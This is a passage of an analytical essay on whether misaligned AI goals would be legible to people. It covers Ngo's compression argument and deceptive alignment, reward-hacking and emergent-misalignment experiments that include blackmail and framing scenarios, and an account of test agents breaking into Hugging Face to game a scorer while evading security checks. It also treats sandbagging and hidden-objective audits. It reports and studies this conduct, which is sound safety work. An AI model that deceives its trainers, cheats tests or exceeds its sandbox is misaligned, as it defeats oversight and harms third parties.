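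Zack Davis made a related objection to a parable in which a great many differently shaped AIs all pass the same test. The parable treats the shapes as equally good candidates, however complicated they are. Davis replied that networks tend to learn simple functions, and that the number of candidates supports no conclusion until we account for this tendency. People have a similar bias toward simple explanations. When a box sticks out on both sides of a tree, we assume it is one box, although two boxes would look the same.

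The parable's author accepted that a bias toward simplicity exists but doubted that it was strong enough to solve the problem. A real but weak bias can still leave most of the probability on goals that are too long to describe. Suppose that the same share of goals fits the training record at every length, and that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training finds that particular goal. Each extra bit also doubles the number of possible goals, so the two effects cancel out, and training is as likely to find some 1,000-bit goal as some 17-bit goal. If each extra bit instead divides the chance by four, 27-bit goals are together about a thousand times less likely than 17-bit ones.

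Another participant in the discussion objected that a function might look weird and complicated to us but be simple in some way we don't know about. Davis did not deny this. He thinks aligning a superintelligence is hard, and he allowed that a more sophisticated counting argument could succeed. But he rejected the step from "many goals would pass the test" to "who knows which we would get". That step requires a view about which goals are simple for a network. The previous section gave reasons to think that these are goals built from human concepts, while Richard Ngo has set out an argument that they are squiggles.

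### Ngo's argument from compression

Ngo, an alignment researcher, published the argument in 2024 as the version of Yudkowsky's case he wished he had known a few years earlier. He did not claim that it was new, that he endorsed it, or that Yudkowsky would, and one reader thought it didn't sound like Yudkowsky at all.

The argument begins with the idea that intelligence compresses information. Ngo treats intelligence as the ability to discover and use patterns. Someone who recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can remember "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel, and a scientific law similarly condenses thousands of observations. He concludes that, however AIs are trained, strong forces will push them to compress their knowledge heavily as they become superintelligent.

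Next, Ngo asks which goals are simplest to represent. He thinks they are *decomposable*, meaning that one can score an outcome by scoring its parts separately and adding up the results. The parts may be moments in time, regions of space, possible worlds or features of the outcome. For a world divided into n regions, the goal would be

U(world) = u(region 1) + u(region 2) + … + u(region n)

A goal that scores each region separately needs only one scoring rule, u, which the AI applies to every region. If the goal also depended on how each pair of regions fitted together, a thousand regions would add 499,500 terms. The smaller the regions are, the less u can refer to. For example, one could check a cubic nanometre for part of a molecule, but could not tell from it whether the world is just.

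Ngo also expects the simplest goals to have a *broad scope*. A goal of making as many squiggles as possible in this room requires a definition of the room, which has many awkward cases, such as whether an open doorway counts. "On this planet" is easier to define, and he thinks "in our lightcone", roughly the part of the universe that we could ever affect, is especially clear. He originally proposed unbounded goals but changed this after the researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate the constraints on rational choice. Ngo calls all such arguments about simplicity vague and speculative.

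Finally, he argues that AIs will *drift toward* these goals. One would expect training to prevent it, because an AI that made squiggles would earn less reward than one that did its job. But an AI with nearly any broad goal could behave well in training for strategic reasons, as a schemer does, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. Suppose, as a simplification, that training minimises

loss from bad behaviour + λ × complexity of the goal

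where λ sets how strongly training favours simplicity. Once the AI behaves well whatever its goal is, changing the goal no longer affects the first term, and training can improve the total only by making the goal simpler. An AI that began with good goals could become steadily more misaligned without any visible change in what it did.

This last step depends on details that the formula leaves out. Engineers don't know how to measure the complexity of a network's goal. They often penalise large parameters, which may or may not favour simpler goals. A deceptive AI must also keep working out what its trainers want and why it should go along with them. That reasoning takes extra machinery in the network, so a network whose goal is just to do the job might be simpler overall, even though that goal is more complicated.

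### The comparison with utilitarians

Ngo uses the utilitarian philosopher as an example of a mind that simplifies its goals. People start with many values, such as honesty, dignity and kindness. Utilitarians come to see these as approximations to a single aim, maximising welfare, but disagree about what welfare is. Some define it as a list of good things, each of which they have to specify. Others define it as the satisfaction of preferences, which avoids the list but counts meaningless preferences as much as sensible ones. Hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure as welfare.

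At the extreme, hedonic utilitarians want to fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged for maximum happiness, whether or not human minds are involved. If scientists ever identify the small brain circuits that produce the most happiness, filling the universe with hedonium will be a kind of squiggle maximisation. Ngo suggests that AIs could acquire such goals for similar reasons, though almost nobody would like what they made. Like the utilitarians, these AIs might behave as before in most everyday situations but radically differently in unusual ones. Ngo says that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism is strongly correlated with intelligence, which he finds somewhat worrying.

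One commenter questioned the comparison, pointing out that the vast majority of philosophers do not want to maximise hedonium. Another wondered whether even those who say they do mean it, since they may still listen to complex music and raise families. Ngo agreed that most are not fully committed but found it striking that they care about hedonium at all. The commenters seem to have the stronger case. Philosophers reflect on their values for a living, and if a few end up with one simple goal while most keep complicated ones, the human evidence for a general drift toward simplicity is weak.

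### Does a simpler concept make a simpler goal?

Ngo soon published objections of his own. Compression makes knowledge slower to use. One could in principle derive all of chemistry from the basic laws of physics, but it is much quicker to remember some chemistry. Similarly, a park ranger who learns evolutionary theory could forget many facts about her animals and rederive them when needed, but it makes more sense to keep the facts and use the theory to organise them. Ngo therefore weakened his premise to say that more intelligent minds will have more *systematic* representations, in which a few simple ideas at the top could in principle generate the rest, even if the mind keeps the rest.

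Ngo then considered whether goals might escape this pressure, since reality does not correct goals in the way it corrects false beliefs. He was not persuaded, partly because he thinks the line between goals and beliefs is blurred, and partly because an AI that pursues its goals hard will keep meeting cases that its old categories don't cover. Its goals will become enormously complicated if it decides each case arbitrarily, and more systematic if it looks for principles to decide them.

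One commenter argued that this confuses a goal with how an AI represents it. An AI choosing from the numbers 1 to 10 might want to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. If it later learns the concept of an even number, it can represent that goal in fewer bits, but it will still pick the same numbers, and nothing has pushed it to want something simpler.

Ngo replied that better concepts often don't match old ones. For example, someone might form a goal about air when people think it is a basic substance, then learn that it is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 1% argon. It is then unclear whether a mixture with slightly different proportions counts as air. Keeping the original goal exactly would require a long list of rulings on such cases, so the person may decide that the goal was really about gases. A different goal would then have replaced the original because it was easier to state.

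Both are right about their own examples, but even the number example partly supports Ngo. If someone adds the numbers from 11 to 20, the AI that wants an even number will accept 12, which the original list either excluded or didn't address. So compressing a goal can change what it favors in new situations. But extending a goal to new cases, or swapping air for gas, is a much smaller change than replacing it with molecular squiggles.

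There is also evidence that smarter minds have more complicated goals. A commenter observed that a dog wants more complicated things than a single-celled paramecium, and people want more complicated things than dogs. A great mathematician may want to prove a theorem that most of us couldn't understand. A smarter mind may represent each goal more compactly, but it can also represent many more things to want. Another commenter noted that the later stages of image-recognition networks respond to larger and more abstract things, such as a whole dog. If an AI's goals used concepts like those, they would not be about tiny regions of space.

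The objection Ngo himself found most compelling is that AIs would try to stop the drift. Like the paperclip maximizer, they would want to keep their current goals, and might even accept being less intelligent to do so. This motive does not weaken as they become more capable. He noted that the objection counts mainly against squiggles, not against misaligned goals in general, since an AI could protect a complicated bad goal just as well.

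Even if every premise held, Ngo's argument would give little support to inscrutability, because its conclusion is that a superintelligence will have one of the simplest possible goals. People might have no idea in advance which squiggle the AI would pursue, and might lack its concepts at first, but squiggles are among the easier goals to describe.

### What reflection might freeze in place

A capable AI might also examine its own goals and change them. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would use its current preferences to decide what counts as a correction. They are replying to people who find self-modification reassuring because an intelligent AI would understand what its designers had wanted and could correct itself. Humans know that evolution selected them for spreading their genes, but they don't respond by donating sperm and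 eggs as often as they can.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish changing a goal from correcting a mistaken belief. Whatever an AI wants, wrong predictions about biology experiments will probably get in its way, so it has a reason to fix them. But if it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will see on reflection that this goal works well, because it leads to such cheesecakes being baked. An AI that keeps revising itself may reach a point where its main preferences stop changing, after which it would have no reason to regard them as defective.

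Yudkowsky and Soares also expect accidents in an AI's development to have lasting effects. They know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had one day when they were about six, and who doubt they would have had it otherwise. They think small twists in an AI's early reflections could similarly let an odd preference win out over all the rest. Familiar motives might also disappear. An AI with an urge to investigate things might learn to calculate which investigations are worthwhile, then remove the urge because it had never come to value curiosity for its own sake. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they warn that an AI could undo its engineers' progress toward humane goals in an afternoon.

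The claim that an AI would judge its goals by its own preferences seems right, but, like Bostrom's argument for declared top goals, it applies to good goals as well as bad ones. Reflection could therefore preserve a recognisable goal if the AI started with one. The claim about accidents has weaker support. Adults may misremember which childhood thoughts mattered, and even if they remember correctly, most people who had different thoughts at six grew up with goals that others can recognise.

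Byrnes also questions whether reflection would remove an AI's more familiar motives. Though a bit uncertain, he thinks people are probably wrong, or at least overstating, when they expect preferences about long-term outcomes to eliminate all others, including preferences about how to act. He suspects that they picture the latter as rules that the AI resents and tries to get around. But someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their full intelligence to be one, and would not want to reason their way out of it.

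### Very simple or very complicated

In the discussion of Ngo's argument, Yudkowsky described two ways an AI's goals could become far more complicated than human ones. First, gradient descent might create internal preferences much faster than evolution and human learning did, and a significant share of those preferences might survive reflection. He thought they were much less likely to survive than to be created, but that survival was possible. Second, a lot of detailed noise might appear in the first version of the AI's reflective process and then become fixed.

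When Ngo asked how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to value small molecular squiggles above all, Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question before that day. He suggested odds of about 1 to 3, or 1 in 4, and did not think this was wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Since a probability of 1 in 4 can't become ten times larger, it makes sense to apply the error to the odds:

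| Error in the odds | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 10 | 3% (odds of 1 to 30) | 77% (10 to 3) |
| A factor of 100 | 0.3% (1 to 300) | 97% (100 to 3) |

The wider range excludes almost nothing. The estimate is useful mainly because it shows that even the inventor of squiggles did not consider them the most likely outcome. It also applies only to superintelligences that nobody controls, so it does not estimate how often training goes wrong.

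A superintelligence should have a very simple goal if compression dominates, but a very complicated one if early noise freezes. The two arguments support different kinds of strange goal, so they don't combine into a stronger case for either one. Evidence that AIs' goals become simpler as the AIs become more capable would support Ngo's argument and count against the idea that accidental details survive.

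The two processes could still operate at different times. An AI that gained control over its own goals early might protect them while they were still tangled, and those goals would clearly be inscrutable. If an AI instead spent a long time in training, behaving well for strategic reasons, any pressure toward simplicity would have longer to act on its goals, so they might not end up inscrutable.

### When strange motives would matter

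Carlsmith, speaking only for himself shortly before he joined Anthropic, thinks it quite plausible that powerful AIs built with current methods will have strange motives. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much follows from this. He accepts that if an AI pursues long-term goals for the world extremely hard, strange motives would lead to a world with almost no value, and nearly human motives with small flaws might do so too. He concludes that developers should avoid building AIs that pursue long-term goals this hard.

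Carlsmith would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue. He thinks their safety depends mostly on how they regard certain actions, such as deceiving their developers, rather than on which future they would like best. Their reasons for refusing could be quite alien, as long as they refused whenever a dangerous opportunity actually arose. He compares them to image classifiers. Specially altered pictures that would never fool a person can fool a classifier, but classifiers can still be reliable enough for practical use, including on pictures unlike those in their training.

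The comparison with image classifiers is less comforting if the AI also has some long-term goals. An AI that wanted something badly enough might look for a plan that its scruples happened not to cover, whereas ordinary photographs aren't chosen to exploit a classifier's mistakes. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, and grants that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI's refusals will extend to new cases. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on an AI to turn down power if it is smarter than humans and has strange drives. If people have to do this with early generations, he wants them to move quickly to something safer.

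Byrnes expects future AI to be much closer to the kind that Carlsmith wants to avoid. He thinks current language models are fairly nice because they learned most of their abilities by imitating people. He illustrates this with a difficult mathematical proof. The chance that a model produces it might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after it learns to predict text, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after training on problems with checkable answers. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, learning to predict text accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. Byrnes says the numbers are partly made up, but on any similar figures the later training mostly selects among things the model had already learned from people.

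Byrnes expects a different type of AI to replace these models. It would use reinforcement learning from start to finish, as he thinks brains do, and would not copy human behaviour just because it had observed it. He predicts that a powerful learner of this type with a badly chosen reward would intelligently pursue "weird and hard-to-predict goals". He strongly expects a superintelligence to have some preferences about the long-term future, although he thinks it could also have other kinds of preferences.

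Even if this forecast is right, people might still be able to describe the goals. Byrnes expects programmers to write the reward in ordinary code. An AI that wanted something close to what that code literally rewards might surprise them, but its goal could still be easy to explain. He and Carlsmith disagree mainly about which systems people will build and where those systems will get their abilities. Their disagreement could also apply to language models, if these come to learn more from reinforcement learning than from human text.

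## What the misbehaviour of current language models shows

Language models already do things their developers did not intend, and people usually explain this behaviour by an apparent motive, such as wanting to pass the tests or wanting to please. Such explanations are easy to find afterwards, so an explanation is evidence of a legible goal only if it also predicts what the model does in situations that were not used to choose it. Some misbehaviour meets this standard fairly well, and some looks more like a habit. Some may be incoherent, meaning that it serves no stable goal.

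### Cheating on tests, and what follows from it

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that language models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in ways unrelated to code, such as sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Its instructions hinted at these tricks. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end of training.

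Jose and Stastny then looked for other misconduct. In one scenario, the model learned that a company was about to install a system that could detect any misalignment, and it had information it could use as blackmail to stop this. In another, it worked for a trading firm that would expand its AI program if one more human manager broke the rules, and it could fabricate a violation. They combined these scenarios with eight measures from simulated conversations into one misalignment score. The score rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

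"It wants its programs to pass the tests" predicts that the model will cheat, but not that it will frame a colleague. A broader description, such as "it has become the kind of character that breaks rules to get ahead", predicts both. It also implies that if trainers tell the model cheating is acceptable, the model should still cheat but behave well elsewhere, like the models whose trainers asked for insecure code. Jose and Stastny tested this using *inoculation prompting*. During training, they told the models that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models cheated, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. This is good support for the broader description, though Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in another replication.

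The model's opinion of cheating was a much worse guide. Jose and Stastny trained a copy of the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating, held to this view under hostile questioning and approved of its own cheating answers. But when it learned to cheat without the inoculation prompt, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs of the other models. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of this model getting the four highest of the nine scores would be 1 in 126. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct that they were supposed to break.

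### Insecure code and villains

The spread of misconduct from cheating is a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task produces broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues reported the first known case in 2025, in models trained on insecure code. In a control that presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the text was nearly identical and only the implied intent differed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a later replication in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters showed 40% misalignment while remaining 99% coherent, so the misbehaviour was not a general breakdown.

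Researchers have tested the persona explanation, in which the model shifts towards a villain it has read about, by altering models' internal activity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a model's activity that four unrelated kinds of bad training data all affected. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reported similar results in four open models, using features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time.

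These interventions are better evidence than a label, because they change the behaviour in the direction the label predicts. But the description "it acts like a villain" leaves out a good deal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They could predict some of this variation from the model's internal activity on each question before the fine-tuning, which is information the villain description doesn't contain.

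The villain's origin is also less clear than the explanation suggests. Vetter and colleagues traced the important features to web pages that told stories of domination and villainy. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, some of the bad answers may come from a mixture of characters rather than one villain with consistent aims. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to be a disposition that people can describe roughly, and nobody has shown that it amounts to a single final goal.

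### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

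METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why they did it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher on contract from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. AI analysis agents labelled the motives of 100 agents that had joined the attack in the busiest hour, and could give each one several labels:

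| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for around 60% of them, and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%.

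The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task, yet they kept working for days. This makes sense if they wanted to fool the scorer, but not if they just wanted the flag. They believed, from reading a paper about the benchmark, that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check and that the agents could have submitted their flags for a perfect score. The agents acted on what they believed about scoring, as we would expect if they cared about the score.

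But an agent that cared only about its own score would not have sacrificed it, and many experiments relied on agents risking failure on their own tasks so that others could learn something. Other agents persuaded one with a large remaining budget to end its run early, and it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agents might be better described as wanting the group to beat the scorer. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had received some training in collaboration, which could explain this, though METR did not investigate.

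Even that description has some odd exceptions. Agents that were using stolen credentials considered emailing a researcher to request access to a dataset. One of them vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the agent that proposed it complied. Agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone. Someone who knew only the agents' apparent goal would have expected them to send the email, and might have expected them to try harder to deceive people.

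This is still the strongest case for a legible goal among current models, because the agents pursued the same end by many different means and through obstacles that were new to them. The 97% figure is less reliable, because METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and the analysis agents ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. METR also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. One agent that became a main coordinator of the attack vaguely hoped to find useful logs. An analysis agent that has to label a transcript with motives may record such a vague hope as a definite aim.

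### Bliss and goblins

Some behaviour looks too strange to suggest a human motive. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's testing, for Claude Opus 4. Researchers had connected two copies of the model and told them, for example, that they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji and passages of silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 such conversations, 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training.

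If the copies were seeking this state, we would expect them to continue until they reached it. But when the researchers let them end the conversation at any time, the copies stopped after about seven turns, typically with thanks and before any spiritual exchanges. This fits a habit better than a goal. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, the interviewer describes the pattern as a feedback loop. Such a loop can escalate without either copy seeking the outcome. If each reply were 10% more rapturous than the one before, to use an invented figure, the conversation would be about twice as rapturous after seven turns as at the start, and more than seventeen times as rapturous after thirty.

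The name "spiritual bliss" has some predictive value, since people have seen the same themes in other Claude models. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the testers had given the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. But the name describes only what the conversations contain. The feedback loop could explain why a slight tendency grows, but not why it was towards mysticism rather than another subject.

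OpenAI has a better explanation for why its models mentioned goblins so often. It traced the habit to the reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which it reported produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Responses from this personality averaged about 78 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the personality's instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because engineers reused the models' answers as training examples, which made later models more likely to use the same words.

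The habit became legible only after the investigation, when people could describe it as using creature metaphors that a reward for playful writing favoured. "It likes goblins" would have been a poor description, because a search of the training data for GPT‑5.5 also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were appropriate. Knowing the cause did not remove the habit at once. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, then rose again with GPT‑5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause.

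*The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, a forum post, argues that the episode confirms the pattern behind the paperclip maximizer, because a narrow reward had effects beyond its intended setting without any strategic thinking. It also warns that the next such habit probably won't be a noun, which is a fair concern because investigators found this one by counting words. But the comparison with paperclips goes too far. Bostrom's AI plans to get more paperclips, while OpenAI reported no model that steered a conversation towards goblins or acted to protect its use of the word.

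### Reasoning that people cannot read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that writing has become hard to follow. An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT‑5 found passages that included "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by a remark about the final steps of some code. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain how such language can arise when reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the correct answer, the model's expected reward on that question is

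P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), summed over every possible z

The reward does not depend on whether a person can read the model's reasoning, z. A model that reasons in textbook English and one that reasons in private shorthand earn the same reward if both are right 90% of the time.

Sullivan and Koller measure the drift by comparing the probabilities a model gives to texts with how often people would produce them. They prove that this kind of reward allows the difference to grow without limit, whereas training on a fixed set of written examples keeps it below some finite bound. The proof does not establish how much drift usually occurs. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced more drift than training on examples when the task required something the original model could not do.

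Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model that reasoned in plain English and gave more correct answers than people do would also count as drifting. The proof therefore does not show that capable models must become unreadable. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, ordinary-looking reasoning followed by a correct answer must have changed its meaning. That may be true for the hardest problems, but it does not show how much readability a model would have to lose in practice.

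The strange passages are best described as a working habit. They are probably not noise, because Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing them made models perform considerably worse. They don't look like a goal either, since nothing suggests that models try to produce them for their own sake. An explanation made the goblins legible, but here we have a plausible account of why models write this way and still can't say what "ear illusions" means. This also limits how well people can identify motives. METR relied on written reasoning to say what the Hugging Face agents wanted, and had to mark some phrases in its paraphrases that it did not understand.

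### Failures that serve no goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several other institutions, asked how much of a model's error is consistent. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average response, and variance is how much its responses differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

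Suppose that the correct answer to a question with four options is A. A model that always picks B has an error-incoherence of zero. Another model picks A 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. If we measure error by squared differences, its bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48, and its variance is 1 − (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.72. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.72 ÷ 1.20, or 60%. (The main results use a different measure of error, but the researchers found the same patterns with this one.)

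Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors became less consistent the longer they reasoned or acted. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer than usual reasoning were substantially less consistent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

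The results are a reason not to attribute every failure to a motive. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. A researcher who had seen only one answer might have taken it as a sign of a settled wish to survive, or of settled indifference.

Inconsistent errors do not show that a model has no goal. A weak chess player who wants to win can still make different mistakes each time in a difficult position. Similarly, a model could have the goal of passing a test and fail erratically because the test is too hard. Consistent errors don't show that a model has a goal either, since they may come from a false belief.

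The measure could also count behaviour driven by an inscrutable goal as noise. In the multiple-choice tests, each attempt came with a different random set of example questions. If a model's choices depended on a detail of those examples that nobody had thought of, its answers would look erratic. Researchers could tell the two apart by repeating the same input many times. Any variation that remained would be random, but if the answers changed only when the input did, the model might be following a rule that nobody had noticed.

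The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against the prediction of industrial accidents. The agents involved acted for much longer than the models in the study, and nearly all the ones METR sampled pursued the same target. But they were reading one another's messages, so they are not 100 independent examples of consistency.

### Preferences that hold steady

There is also evidence that models have consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred. They argue that language models have coherent value systems that emerge without anyone designing them. A model's preferences count as coherent if one number for each outcome, its utility, can account for all the model's choices, for instance through the same formula that links a grader's scores to users' preferences. No set of numbers would fit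 a model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so if 500 numbers predict nearly all the choices, the model is very consistent.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely make such circular choices between gambles. The amount of risk they would accept differed by a factor of nearly four between model families. To check the method, the researchers trained an open model to have a known attitude to risk, and the method recovered it accurately from choices the model had not seen in training. But the models had to choose with a single token, and the paper leaves open whether the preferences would survive longer deliberation.

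Preferences matter less if they don't affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave models the same writing task and varied only whether success would lead to an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake rated the writing, and the paper reports a gap between measured utility and behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites one study that found only moderate coherence between models' stated preferences and their actual choices, and another that found that different models state almost identical values but often depart from them in their behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the size of the gap depends on the way researchers ask.

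Some preferences show up in behaviour. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Its choices ranked 87.2% of the harmful tasks below doing nothing, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. The short description "it dislikes harmful tasks" also predicted other behaviour, as the model was more likely to end simulated conversations in which users asked for harmful content.

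These findings are compatible with the hot mess study, since a model could have steady preferences in brief choices and lose track of them over a long task. They are weaker evidence about whether goals are legible. A table of 500 utilities is consistent, but it can be described briefly in human concepts only if the numbers follow a pattern that people can state. The researchers also wrote the outcomes in ordinary language, so they could find only preferences about things that already had names.

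### Who supplies the name

Developers tend to describe their models' motives in psychological terms. According to *Model Welfare Assessment*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during episodes of "distress-driven reward hacking". Researchers could test this explanation. If distress drives the cheating, reducing the internal signs of distress should reduce the cheating, even on tasks unlike those that suggested the label. Without such a test, the word "distress" may reflect how the episodes look to people more than what caused them.

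Asking a model about its motives does not settle what they are, because it learned to talk about motives from human writing and later training. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 transcripts of the spiritual conversations, it described them as joyous and said they served things it valued, such as creativity and connection. It would probably have given a fitting explanation whatever had caused them. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on the system card for a later Claude model, concludes that the model seems to have learned to give approved answers about itself. Even an answer that sounds sincere can be a bad basis for predicting behaviour, as Jose and Stastny found with a model that praised cheating and was then corrupted by it.

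Names that fit today's models may also fit later ones less well. Current models learned about familiar characters, such as the villain and the loyal team member, from human text. Sullivan and Koller found that separate runs of reinforcement learning, starting from the same model and data, produced different ways of writing. If later models rely more on such training, investigators who have learned to read one model's reasoning may have to start again with the next.

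## Auditing a model for a goal the auditor cannot name

An alignment audit investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. To find a wrong goal, an auditor has to notice that something other than the intended goal is driving the model's behaviour, name it, and confirm the name by using it to predict behaviour she has not yet seen.

Suppose a company trains an assistant on its users' approval, and the assistant comes to want that approval. An auditor who sees it praise a bad business plan might guess this goal. She could then predict that it will condemn the same plan when another user hopes to be talked out of it. An assistant that wanted to help would point out the flaw to both users, so a correct prediction would be good evidence for her guess.

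Now suppose that the assistant pursues the unnamed bundle of text features. The auditor might still notice that something is wrong, for example if the assistant keeps choosing the worse of two drafts for a web page that nobody will rate. But she couldn't name its goal, because no short description would predict its choices well. "It likes warmth and lists" would work for some new drafts and fail for others. She could instead train a second network on the assistant's past choices to predict its next ones. However, that network might predict poorly what the assistant would do with powers it has never had, which is what she most needs to know.

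Auditors can also fail to notice behaviour that is easy to describe. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 exercise in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests. Auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify the ones that were underperforming.

### An objective planted on purpose

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others trained a model to have a hidden goal and had four teams investigate it without knowing the goal. Three teams found the goal, which was to do whatever the model believed reward models, the graders used in training, would score highly.

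*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the goal was planted in a version of the model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first learned from text that included synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

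The other five preferences show the difference between naming a habit and naming a goal. An auditor who noticed the model adding chocolate to a savoury recipe would have found a habit, which would give her no reason to expect bad medical advice. If she worked out that the model was exploiting what it had read about graders, she could look up the list of preferences and predict how it would act on the five it had never practised.

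The list also makes this objective look a little like the bundle of text features. To someone who has never heard of the Oxford paper, the model appears to have dozens of unrelated preferences that a full description would have to list one by one. The paper makes it possible to describe them all in one sentence, but no such document would exist for a bundle that training produced by accident.

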